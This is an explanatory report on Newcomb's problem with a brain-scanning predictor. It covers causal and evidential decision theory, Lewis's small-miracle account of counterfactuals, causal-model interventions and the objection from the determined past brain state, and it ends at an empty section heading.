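# Causal decision theory, the fixed past and the predictor who reads your brain

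## What is Newcomb's problem, and what does causal decision theory advise?

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice in which two widely accepted rules give opposite advice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have since used it as the main test case between two theories. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the option with the best expected causal consequences. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the option that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on choosing it. The two theories usually agree, since an act that tends to bring about a good result is normally also a sign that the result is coming, but they disagree in Newcomb's problem.

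### The boxes and the scan

Two boxes are in front of you. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or both boxes, which they call two-boxing. Yesterday a predictor scanned your brain and predicted from the scan which you would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected you to two-box. Nobody has touched the boxes since. You know all of this, and you know that the predictor is very rarely wrong.

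| | Scan indicated one-boxing (box full) | Scan indicated two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Most versions of Newcomb's problem don't specify how the predictor works. Weber State University's *Newcomb's Paradox*, a classroom statement of the rules, lets the reader imagine God, a superior intelligence from another planet or a supercomputer that can probe your brain. This report focuses on the brain-reader because its prediction has a definite physical basis, the state of your brain at the time of the scan (the "past brain state"). That state leads to your choice today and, through the scan, to the contents of the box. The choice and the contents are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares this to medical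 cases in which one underlying condition produces both a symptom and a pattern of behaviour.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) argues that much of the story can be removed without losing the problem. The prediction need not come before the choice, provided that nothing you do now affects it. Making the prediction a day early is just a convenient way to ensure this. Nor does anyone have to form a belief about you. An automatic process is enough if its result could be used to predict your choice and the million depends on that result.

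People tend to think the right answer is obvious, but they disagree about what it is. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### The two calculations

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave CDT its best-known formula in 1978, working from an idea that Robert Stalnaker had put to Lewis in a letter of 1972:

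U(A) = Σₒ Pr(A □→ o) × D(o)

A is one of your options, and o is a possible outcome. D(o) is the desirability of that outcome, measured in dollars for simplicity. Pr is your credence, or degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. The box-arrow forms a counterfactual, a statement of the form "if A were the case, o would be the case". So Pr(A □→ o) is your confidence that o would result if you chose A. You multiply that confidence by the desirability of o, do the same for every other outcome, and add up the results (the Σ). The counterfactuals must be causal, which means they hold fixed whatever the antecedent does not causally influence, as Gallow explains in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*.

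EDT's formula differs in one place:

V(A) = Σₒ Pr(o | A) × D(o)

Pr(o | A) is the conditional probability of o given A, which is your credence that A and o are both true divided by your credence that A is true. It measures how strongly A indicates o, whatever the reason for the connection. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads on the first toss, you should become more confident that it will land heads on the second, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. Connections of this kind affect V but not U.

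In CDT's calculation, let q be your credence that the opaque box is full. Your choice does not causally affect the contents, so the probability that you would find a million in that box is q whether you one-boxed or two-boxed.

U(one-box) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q

U(two-box) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever q is, but the value of both options depends heavily on what you expect to choose. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who is sure that she will two-box should put q at 0.01, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 and two-boxing worth $11,000. Someone nearly sure that she will one-box should put q near 0.99, which makes them worth about $990,000 and $991,000.

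For EDT we need the predictor's reliability, r, the probability that the prediction is correct given either choice.

V(one-box) = r × 1,000,000 + (1 − r) × 0 = 1,000,000r

V(two-box) = r × 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000r is greater than 1,001,000, which means r must exceed 0.5005. The predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At 99% reliability, one-boxing has a value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Lewis, who derived the threshold, stated it for a predictor that may be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other. The average of the two reliabilities has to exceed 0.5005. A scanner that correctly predicted 60% of two-boxers and only 45% of one-boxers would therefore still give one-boxing the higher value, $450,000 to $401,000.

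Lewis preferred a version of CDT that uses dependency hypotheses instead of probabilities of counterfactuals. A dependency hypothesis is a complete hypothesis about how the things you care about depend causally on your options. To evaluate an option, you work out how good it would be under each hypothesis and weight the results by your credence in the hypotheses. The two that matter here are that the opaque box contains the million whatever you do, and that it is empty whatever you do. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 under both, so this version also recommends it.

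### Dominance, and the reply to it

The argument for two-boxing doesn't require probabilities. The opaque box is either full or empty. If it is full, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. In decision theory, one option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. A column in Scientific American (1974) asked what you should do if you knew that other people could see into the opaque box from the far side. If one of them is your friend, she knows that you will leave with $1,000 more if you take both boxes, whatever she sees, and she hopes that you will.

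The standard reply is that dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts. A student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail uses the same pattern of argument and reaches a silly conclusion, because studying affects whether he passes. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American made a similar objection about Newcomb's problem, that the probability that the box is full given one choice differs from the probability given the other. If you instead divide the possibilities into "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong", which can be probabilistically independent of what you choose, neither choice dominates. One-boxing pays $999,000 more if the prediction is correct, and two-boxing pays $1,001,000 more if it is wrong.

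This shifts the disagreement to the kind of independence that states must have. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, EDT requires states that are probabilistically independent of your acts, CDT requires states that are causally independent of them, and each side thinks the other is repeating the student's mistake. But the two-boxer has a good reply. The student's argument fails because studying helps him to pass, whereas nothing you do at the table helps to fill the box.

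### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers have a blunter argument, which is that people who take one box end up richer. Among those who have faced the predictor, most who took one box are millionaires, while most who took both have $1,000. If the predictor is 99% reliable, one-boxers should average about $990,000 and two-boxers about $11,000. Everyone, including the two-boxers, could foresee this. One-boxers therefore ask what use a theory of rational choice is if its followers predictably end up poorer than the people who ignore it.

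In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis gave the two-boxers' answer, which he took from Gibbard and Harper. The two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. For nearly all of them, the million wasn't there when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people it expected to take one box. Two-boxers regard taking one box as irrational. If a good predictor rewards that choice, the people who make it will end up rich, but on the two-boxers' view their wealth doesn't make the choice rational. In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe tells her one-boxing rival, Erica, that the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. Chloe also brings up an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Once you can see what is in the boxes, your choice gives you no further evidence about their contents, so EDT also recommends taking both. Yet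 a predictor could still reward people whom it expected to take only one. An evidentialist who dismisses the question "Why ain'cha rich?" in the transparent game needs a reason to take it seriously in Newcomb's problem.

Lewis did not expect his answer to change anyone's mind. Suppose the predictor announces, and you believe, that the million will now go to whoever makes the choice that EDT condemns. The announcement would make that choice excellent news, so EDT would no longer condemn it, and the policy would contradict itself. An evidentialist can therefore deny that foreseeable riches ever go to the irrational, and can keep treating the one-boxers' wealth as a sign that they chose rationally. Lewis called the result a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) likewise argues that the taunt does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

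A two-boxer can consistently accept that, before the scan, you would benefit from becoming the kind of person who one-boxes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a causal decision theorist can recommend doing so. Changing your brain on Monday affects what a scanner finds on Tuesday. By Wednesday, when you choose, the scan is over, and CDT evaluates the acts open to you then.

### Determinism and the past brain state

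The defence of two-boxing relies heavily on one counterfactual. *Two-boxing is irrational*, which argues for one-boxing, points out that someone who already expects to two-box can justify doing so only by the aim of getting more than she would get if she were to one-box. She therefore has to ask what she would find if she took only one box. CDT's answer is that the contents would be the same, because they do not depend causally on her choice. That answer is easy to accept while the predictor's method is left vague, but harder once we say how the predictor works.

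Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. In Gallow's formulation, if the laws are deterministic, two possible worlds that both obey them can differ only if their initial conditions differ. Two such worlds with the same initial conditions therefore contain all the same decisions.

Newcomb's problem does not need determinism. CDT and EDT would give different advice even if the scanner were right only 51% of the time, and no one would infer determinism from that record. But if a reading of your neurons almost always predicts your choice a day later, the natural explanation is that your past brain state largely settles what you do. Determinism is the limiting case, in which the past settles your choice completely. *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* assumes deterministic laws of behaviour to construct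 an infallible predictor, a collection of beings many orders of magnitude smaller than the player who measure the player's physical state. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, suggests a simpler predictor that knows the laws and the earlier facts that will affect your choice, and has the computing power to work out what you will do.

Suppose that your brain state yesterday, together with the laws of nature, settled that you would take both boxes. The scanner read that state, so the opaque box is empty. According to CDT, you would have got nothing by one-boxing. But that brain state, under those laws, does not lead to one-boxing. If you had one-boxed because your brain was in a different state yesterday, the scan would presumably have come out differently too, and the box would have been full.

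CDT's formula leaves open which of these situations to imagine, because that depends on how we read the box-arrow. Dorst shows that the reading can change which choice comes out better. If the prediction matches the choice in every nearby possible world, and we evaluate the counterfactuals by looking at those worlds, then "if I took one box, it would be full" and "if I took both, the opaque one would be empty" are both true. On Gibbard and Harper's own formula, one-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Gibbard and Harper get their $1,000 advantage for two-boxing by keeping the contents of the box the same under both suppositions. With a brain-reading predictor, that means keeping the scan the same too, so their result depends on whether you may suppose that you choose differently without supposing that the scan was different.

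## Why does causal decision theory hold the past fixed when it imagines a different choice?

A counterfactual backtracks when it implies that a difference at one time would have meant a difference at some earlier time. For example, "If you had one-boxed, yesterday's scan would have come out differently" backtracks, while "If you had one-boxed, you would have found the box just as the predictor left it" does not. Causal decision theorists can accept that backtracking counterfactuals are sometimes true, but they claim that you shouldn't use them to decide what to do.

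### The person on the roof

You are standing on the roof of a tall building with no safety net below. A friend tells you that if you jumped, you would die. You answer that you don't want to die, so if you jumped, there would be a net and you would live.

The example comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Gallow thinks that you and your friend are both right, because you hold different things fixed. Your friend holds fixed the absence of a net and works out what the jump would cause, while you hold fixed your wish to live and work out what must have come before the jump. If you both held the same things fixed, you would be contradicting each other. Jackson, however, thought that your answer was false as a counterfactual, and that you had confused a counterfactual with an indicative conditional, the kind a passer-by might use on seeing you leap ("if she jumped, there must be a net").

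Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, uses a similar case. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help so soon after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help him. Lewis accepts that this reasoning can rightly persuade us, but observes that the effect wears off. If someone asks whether Jim is losing anything today by being too proud to ask, we say no, because Jack would refuse, and we are again treating the quarrel as a fact. This is suggestive because people ask what they would gain or lose when they are deciding what to do.

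### Lewis's small miracle

Lewis explains the shift by saying that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles how we read them. We might say that if Caesar had commanded in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, depending on what we keep fixed about him. On what Lewis calls the standard resolution of the vagueness, the past stays as it was and past causes somehow fail to have their usual effects. In Jim's case, the quarrel still happens, but he swallows his pride and asks anyway. A special context, such as just after someone has offered a backtracking argument, can make another resolution appropriate for a while.

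Lewis could have built the fixed past into his definition of counterfactuals by keeping the actual past, joining the imagined present smoothly onto it, and letting the actual laws run forward from there. He thought this definition gave the right answers in ordinary cases but was too rigid, because it ruled out in advance any story of time travel or precognition. He preferred a more general rule, on which "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but without C. This rule still needs an account of what counts as similar.

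Lewis answered it by working backwards from a counterfactual he took to be true. Suppose President Nixon never pressed the nuclear button, the button worked perfectly, and the laws are deterministic. Then if Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world in which he presses it and the signal fails looks much more like ours than a world destroyed by war. Lewis therefore compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button.

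In one kind of world, everything matches the actual world exactly until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, contrary to the actual laws, and war follows. In another kind, nothing ever breaks the actual laws, so given determinism, the past must be different all the way back. Lewis also considered a world with a second small miracle, which stops the signal in the wire but leaves Nixon's fingerprints on the button and the click on the tape. In the last kind, a vast miracle stops the signal and removes every trace of the press, so that the future matches ours perfectly.

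The counterfactual about the holocaust comes out true only if the world with the extra neurons and the war is the closest of these. To get that result, Lewis ranked the considerations as follows:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of exact match with the actual world as large as possible.
3. Avoid small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance.

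A miracle in this sense is an event in another possible world that breaks the laws of the actual world but not the laws of its own, since a law has no exceptions in the world where it holds.

Under the ranking, a small miracle is worth accepting if it preserves the whole past up to that point. Lewis also credits the philosopher Jonathan Bennett with a practical reason for rejecting the miracle-free world. If counterfactuals backtracked without limit, they would be useless, because we know far too little to work out which are true.

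Suppose that in Newcomb's problem you took both boxes and the opaque one was empty. On this ranking, the closest world where you one-box has the same past brain state, the same scan and the same empty box. Moments before you choose, a few neurons fire that would not have fired under the actual laws, and you take only the opaque box. CDT relies on the counterfactual that you would have got nothing if you had one-boxed.

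The four rules don't mention the past or the future. Lewis derives the fixed past from the claim that one small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from ours, but no small miracle could make it rejoin ours exactly, because by then the traces have spread too far. Elga disputes this in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, arguing from the physics of irreversible processes that Lewis's analysis fails to make the past independent of the present in many ordinary cases. If Elga is right, a causal decision theorist can't justify holding the scan fixed just by citing the ranking. She would have to stipulate that the past is fixed or derive this from facts about causation.

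### Could the imagined change reach back to the scan?

Even on Lewis's account, the past is not fixed right up to the moment of choice. If a match at rest a foot from the striking surface had been struck at noon, and everything before noon had been exactly as it was, the match would have crossed a foot of space in no time. Lewis therefore allows a transition period, beginning shortly before the supposed event, in which the imagined world departs from the actual one. He hoped that there would usually be no definite truth about how the transition would go, because otherwise he would find it hard to explain why this brief dependence of earlier events on later ones was not backward causation.

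In the usual story the scan took place yesterday, and under the ranking it falls outside the transition period. In one world your neurons misfire a moment before you choose, and in another they misfire yesterday, before the scan. If one small miracle is enough in both, the world with the late misfire is closer, because it matches the actual world exactly for almost a full day longer.

But the ranking doesn't limit how many seconds before the choice the closest world can diverge from ours, so in some versions of the story the scan might differ too. If the predictor scans you a fraction of a second before you choose, a smooth change to the other choice might already have had to begin. Choosing differently would then involve a different brain state at the time of the scan. Or yesterday's brain state might have affected so many separate parts of your brain by today that no small miracle could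 now reverse your choice. Lewis's ranking gives avoiding a big miracle priority over extending the match with the actual past, so the closest world might have diverged before the scan. Lewis's mention of a few extra neurons suggests that he didn't expect this in ordinary cases, but the answer depends on how brains work.

Suppose that the scan ends, and the predictor fills or empties the box, a tenth of a second before you choose. Your choice still has no causal effect on the scan or the box's contents. But if Lewis's counterfactuals made the contents depend on your choice, using them in CDT's formula could favour one-boxing for a reason unrelated to what your choice causes. A causal decision theorist should therefore treat Lewis's ranking as a fallible guide to causal counterfactuals. She needs to hold the scan fixed because your choice does not causally influence it, however recent it was.

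### Cutting the arrow

Causal models meet that need directly. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed a method of drawing causal relations as arrows between variables, with an equation for how each variable depends on its causes. To evaluate a counterfactual, you carry out an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value while cutting it off from its usual causes. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, introduces the method with Pearl's example of a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the order leads the captain to signal, the signal leads two executioners to fire, and either shot alone would kill the prisoner. Write U for the order, C for the signal, X and Y for the two shots and D for the death, with 1 for "it happens" and 0 for "it doesn't":

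C = U, X = C, Y = C, D = max(X, Y)

Suppose the court gave the order and the prisoner died. Would he have lived if executioner X had held his fire? To intervene is to delete the equation X = C, set X to 0 and leave everything else unchanged. The captain still signals, the other executioner still fires, and the prisoner still dies. If you keep the equation X = C instead, X = 0 means the captain did not signal, so neither man fired and the prisoner lived.

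We can model Newcomb's problem in the same way, assuming a perfect predictor to keep the arithmetic simple. Let B be 1 if your past brain state is the kind that leads to one-boxing and 0 if it is the kind that leads to two-boxing. S is the scan result, M is whether the million is in the box, and A is your choice, with 1 for one-boxing.

S = B, M = S, A = B

Payoff = 1,000,000 × M + 1,000 × (1 − A)

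Suppose B is 0, so you take both boxes and get $1,000. There are two ways to work out what would have happened if you had one-boxed.

| | Past brain state (B) | Scan (S) | Million (M) | Choice (A) | You get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Intervention: set A to 1 and delete A = B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $0 |
| Backtracking: set A to 1 and keep every equation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

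If B is 1 instead, you one-box and get $1,000,000, and an intervention that made you two-box would get you $1,001,000. Two-boxing is $1,000 better either way, as CDT's calculation requires. Critics attack the intervention row because it combines a brain state that leads to two-boxing with an act of one-boxing.

An intervention needs no transition period. You cut the causal arrows into the choice itself, so the scan stays as it was even if it finished only a moment earlier. But you need to know the arrows before you can evaluate the counterfactual. Lewis wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, and Stern describes how the causal modellers gave up that ambition. One of them, James Woodward, had argued that the kind of similarity that rules out backtracking is most naturally understood in causal terms. He also complained that Lewis's criteria were often too unclear to settle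 whether a counterfactual was true, and that it was not at all clear why anyone should judge similarity by them. The loss seems small for decision theory, because someone facing the two boxes already knows, without an analysis of causation, that her choice doesn't affect their contents.

### Effects and signs

Stern uses an example to explain why someone making a decision should want to hold the past fixed. Pete Carroll is an American football coach whose team lost the 2015 Super Bowl after he called a passing play near the end. To call better plays, Carroll needs to know what a running play would have led to from the position he was in, because he could use the answer if he were ever in a similar position again. Knowing what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a running play would not help him call better plays.

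A backtracking counterfactual mixes that information with what your choice is a sign of. To get from "you one-box" to "you find a million", you reason back from the choice to the brain state that would have produced it, then forward to the scan and the box. The backward step treats your choice as a sign of that brain state, and your choice causes nothing along the route. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the route tracks the auspiciousness of one-boxing and not its efficacy.

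Ignoring the distinction can lead to dangerous decisions. Someone on the roof who planned by the conditional "if I jumped, there would be a net" would conclude that jumping was safe. Jim, planning the same way, would go to Jack's house expecting a warm welcome.

But these cases don't refute EDT. You can see that there is no net, and Jim remembers the quarrel. Given what you can see, a net is still very unlikely conditional on your jumping, so under EDT you should also stay where you are. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the opaque box is closed, and your choice is evidence about what is in it.

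Medical cases make a fairer comparison because the earlier state is hidden in them too. Suppose a hidden condition causes both an illness and a liking for some harmless pleasure. "If you gave up the pleasure, you would not have had the condition" may be true as a backtracking counterfactual, but giving up the pleasure would leave your health unchanged. A one-boxer can argue that Newcomb's problem differs in some important way, but it isn't enough to point out that a different choice would have come from a different brain, because the same is true of the person who gives up the pleasure.

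The causal side risks circularity too. Dorst quotes Gibbard and Harper's definition of causal independence: a state is causally independent of a choice between A and B when "it would obtain if you did A" and "it would obtain if you did B" are either both true or both false. If we allow backtracking counterfactuals into the definition, the contents of the box stop being causally independent of your choice. So we can't use the definition to justify excluding backtracking, because Gibbard and Harper must already have excluded it.

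### How far do dependency hypotheses help?

Lewis's later version of CDT seems to avoid the problem, since its formula contains no counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it in this form, adapted here to the notation used for the other formulas:

U(A) = Σₖ Pr(K) × D(K & A)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, and D(K & A) is how desirable it would be to do A with K true. The weight Pr(K) is not conditional on the act, so any evidence the act gives about which K is true doesn't affect the calculation. For example, "The box is empty whatever you do" gets the same weight when you evaluate one-boxing as when you evaluate two-boxing.

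The formula also covers cases that are a problem for Gibbard and Harper's formula. If one of your options is to toss a coin, there may be no fact about how it would land. The probabilities of "if you tossed it, it would land heads" and "if you tossed it, it would land tails" might then fail to add up to 1. A dependency hypothesis can instead be that tossing the coin would give heads a chance of one half. The hypotheses in Newcomb's problem also needn't describe your neurons or explain how you came to make the other choice.

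This frees CDT's formula from counterfactuals, but we still have to say what makes a dependency hypothesis true, and Lewis's own answer uses counterfactuals. In his paper on time's arrow, he analyses causation as a chain of counterfactual dependences, read under the standard resolution, and Gallow notes that he defined dependency hypotheses by counterfactual independence. Lewis's version of CDT therefore still involves the small miracle and the transition period. In *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis (1981) suggested that the rival versions of the theory had more in common than was apparent.

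A philosopher who doesn't analyse causation in Lewis's way can take the causal facts as given, as the causal modellers do, and use them to sort the hypotheses without a theory of similarity between worlds. But she can't present the formula as an independent argument for holding the contents of the box fixed, because she already held them fixed when she sorted the hypotheses by what depends causally on her act.

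Some philosophers doubt that the separation can be complete even then. According to the encyclopedia, Brian Hedden argues that CDT's guiding idea is to choose the option that would have a good outcome if you took it, which is not strictly the same as choosing an act with good effects. He proposes renaming the theory "counterfactual decision theory", though Gallow sees no need for the new name. If Hedden is right about the guiding idea, dependency hypotheses are a convenient way to do the calculations, but counterfactuals still explain why the calculations matter.

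### Fernandes's branch points

Lewis chose his ranking because it gave the verdicts people already accept. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, objects that a method built this way does not explain why anyone should care about the verdicts. She thinks we should first identify a purpose for counterfactuals and then evaluate them in whatever way suits that purpose.

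The job she gives them is to guide reasoning from evidence. To evaluate "if A were the case, C would be the case", you rewind the world to a branch point, a time no later than A when A and not-A were both reasonably probable. More exactly, it is the latest time at which their probabilities were as close to 0.5 as they ever get. You then ask how probable C is given A and the history up to the branch point:

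P(C | A & Prior)

Under deterministic laws, Prior is the large-scale history of the world, without the exact position and motion of every particle. Leaving out those details allows the probabilities to fall between 0 and 1, even though the full details would determine everything that happens.

Suppose your friend Clare met you at a café as planned. What would have happened if she hadn't come? Fernandes goes back to a time before Clare set out, when some mishap might well have kept her at home. If she hadn't come, there would probably have been a mishap, and you would probably have had a text message explaining it. A late miracle would instead have Clare do something roughly like swerving inexplicably past the café door at the last second. Fernandes's counterfactual backtracks, and Fernandes thinks it should, because someone waiting in a café wants to know what an absence would be evidence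 of.

Her proposal also gives a partial defence of holding the past fixed when you deliberate. Decisions respond to many reasons in complicated ways, and deliberation may make no sense if you are already certain how it will end. People therefore usually deliberate at a branch point for their own decision. When Hamish wonders whether drinking the wine would give him a headache, the branch point is the time of his deliberation, and everything large-scale before then stays as it was. The counterfactuals that are useful as evidence are then also useful for choosing.

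But this fails when earlier events settle the decision. Fernandes imagines a reliable fly-swatter who decides to swat when, and only when, there is a fly in front of her. The fly's presence settles her decision before she makes it, so the branch point is earlier, when the fly might or might not have come. If she had not decided to swat, there would have been no fly. The brain-reader puts you in much the same position. Once the machine has recorded a scan that indicates two-boxing, you are about 99% likely to two-box, so the branch point for your choice is probably before the scan. If we go back to that point and suppose that you one-box, the box is very probably full.

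Fernandes argues that no single kind of counterfactual can guide us to both evidence and control. A counterfactual about evidence has to preserve the usual regularities, even if the past must change, while one about control has to hold the past fixed, even if something irregular must happen. She would therefore not conclude that you control the contents of the box. She thinks Lewis got into difficulty by trying to satisfy both demands at once.

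She prefers a different test for control, under which you control an outcome if your decision raises its probability, given your evidence, in the course of reasonable deliberation. You have access to your own beliefs and desires while you deliberate. If they account for the whole connection between earlier events and your decision, then your decision gives you no further evidence about the past once you have taken them into account, so by this test you don't control the past. The causal decision theorist can then hold the past fixed without supposing a miracle. This argument is weaker when the predictor reads your neurons, because the scanner may detect something you can't find by introspection. Your choice would then still be evidence about the scan after you had considered everything you know about your own mind. Unless some norm of reasonable deliberation excludes such a case, the test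 would imply that you control the contents of the box, which no causal decision theorist could accept.

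## What is the objection from the past brain state?

Critics of CDT say a brain state that leads to one choice could not have been followed by the other. Real brains are too complicated to show exactly where the problem is, so it helps to consider a very simple machine instead.

### A machine with one switch

At nine o'clock a switch inside the machine is at either 1 or 0. Let S be the position of the switch itself, not the result of scanning it. A scanner reads S, puts the million in the opaque box if S is 1, and leaves the box empty if S is 0. At ten o'clock the machine takes only the opaque box if S is 1 and both boxes if S is 0. It may spend the hour in between weighing up reasons, but its choice always follows this rule. The machine knows all of this, but it can't see its own switch.

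There are four ways to pair a switch position with a choice:

| Switch at nine (S) | Opaque box | Choice at ten | Payoff | Obeys the machine's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | One box | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| 1 | Full | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | No |
| 0 | Empty | One box | $0 | No |
| 0 | Empty | Both boxes | $1,000 | Yes |

A machine with this rule can leave with $1,000,000 or with $1,000. It never leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing.

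CDT holds S and the box fixed and varies only the choice. If S is 1, it compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. If S is 0, it compares nothing with $1,000. In each comparison, one pair of S and choice obeys the rule and the other breaks it. CDT never compares the two pairs that obey the rule, because they have different values of S.

The machine doesn't know S, so it has to average. Suppose its credence that S is 1 is 0.5.

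U(one-box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

U(two-box) = 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

Of the $501,000 for two-boxing, $500,500 comes from the case where the machine takes both boxes and finds the million, which never happens to any such machine. The $500,000 for one-boxing is too low because the machine gives finding the box empty as much weight as finding it full, and no such machine ever one-boxes and finds the box empty.

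### The argument in steps

For a brain under deterministic laws, the objection runs as follows:

1. Your past brain state and the laws of nature settle which choice you make.
2. The predictor reads that state, and the contents of the box depend on the reading.
3. Your choice does not causally influence your past brain state or the contents of the box.
4. To evaluate an option, CDT tells you to suppose that you take it while holding fixed whatever your choice does not causally influence.
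5. So, for the option you don't take, CDT tells you to suppose a history in which your past brain state comes before a choice that it does not lead to under the actual laws.
6. An imagined choice should count in a decision only if it comes with a past that leads to it under the actual laws.
7. So CDT evaluates the option you don't take by a history that should not count.
8. Under the actual laws, a past that leads to one-boxing also leads to a full box, and a past that leads to two-boxing also leads to an empty one.
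9. So you should compare $1,000,000 with $1,000, and take one box.

Step 8 holds for the machine because its switch has only two positions. For a brain, we must also assume that any past leading to the other choice would have given a different scan.

A causal decision theorist can accept the first five steps. Lewis openly accepts step 5 when he posits a small miracle. The dispute is mostly about step 6, which we can call backtracking consistency, though this isn't an established term.

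The objection has to show more than that CDT's imagined history is impossible, because every counterfactual in a deterministic world raises a similar puzzle, which Dorr (2016) describes in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*. If you had blinked once more than you did while reading the last sentence, it is natural to think that the distant past and the laws of nature would both have been exactly the same. Under determinism, they couldn't both have been. The same puzzle arises if you had made a different decision.

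The one-boxer therefore has to give up one of the facts too. If the switch is actually at 0, the machine could one-box and find a million only if the switch were set differently, and it could one-box and find nothing only if the rule failed. Since neither is possible given all the facts, the critic needs a reason for keeping the rule and supposing that the switch was set differently.

### Laws, stipulations and payoffs

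Critics may object to the pairs that break the rule on three grounds: that the imagined history violates the laws of nature, that it violates the story's stipulation that the predictor is right, or that counting these pairs gives weight to payoffs nobody can receive. These objections are easy to confuse because they all apply to the same two rows of the table, but small changes to the machine separate them.

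Suppose the scanner misreads the switch one time in a hundred. The prediction then no longer has to be right, so both of the strange payoffs are possible. If the switch is at 1 and the scanner reads 0, the machine obeys its rule, takes one box and gets nothing. If the switch is at 0 and the scanner reads 1, it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Only the complaint about the laws remains, because one-boxing with the switch at 0 still breaks the machine's rule.

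Suppose instead that the scanner is perfect, but that a genuinely random process could make the machine ignore its switch at ten. The story stipulates that this never happens. One-boxing with the switch at 0 then breaks no law, but it still contradicts the stipulation that the prediction is right. Nobody ever leaves with nothing, though the laws would allow it, so whether the complaint about payoffs applies depends on what "can" means.

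The complaint about payoffs also doesn't depend on a theory of counterfactuals. You could accept everything Lewis says about small miracles, and agree that the machine with its switch at 0 would have got nothing by one-boxing, and still think that it should give no weight to a payoff it is certain never to receive.

The best-known version of the objection mainly concerns the stipulation. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an agent called Carl, who follows CDT and faces a perfect predictor. He takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. He says that if he had taken only one, he would have left with nothing. In the situation he describes, a perfect predictor has made a mistake. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, such predictors "inexplicably falter exactly when Carl makes his current decision". They say this reasoning relies on impossible interventions. In their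 own theory, functional decision theory (FDT), the prediction changes along with the choice.

The objection is that what Carl imagines when he weighs his options doesn't match what he believes, not that his beliefs are false. He knows that the predictor never fails. A version of an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus illustrates how this mismatch can be costly. Death will come for the man tomorrow and has already written down where to find him, using a perfect prediction. The man can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. He values survival at $1,000,000.

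Let p be Carl's credence that he will stay, which is also his credence that Death will be in Damascus. CDT treats Death's location as independent of his choice:

U(stay) = (1 − p) × 1,000,000

U(flee) = p × 1,000,000 − 1,000

If p is 0.3, staying looks worth $700,000, although Carl is certain that he will die if he stays. Someone then offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. If he lets the coin decide, he has a real 50% chance of surviving, which is worth $499,499 after subtracting the price of the coin and half the cost of the journey. But whatever p is, at least one of the two formulas gives $499,500 or more, so Carl turns down the coin and dies.

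This is a bad result for CDT, but it isn't clear that the past brain state explains it. In the Damascus case, Carl's preferred option changes with his expectations about himself, while in Newcomb's problem CDT recommends two-boxing whatever you expect. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts much of the objection from determinism, but he thinks Arif Ahmed's paper on this kind of case reveals a different problem with CDT.

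### Does causal decision theory contradict itself?

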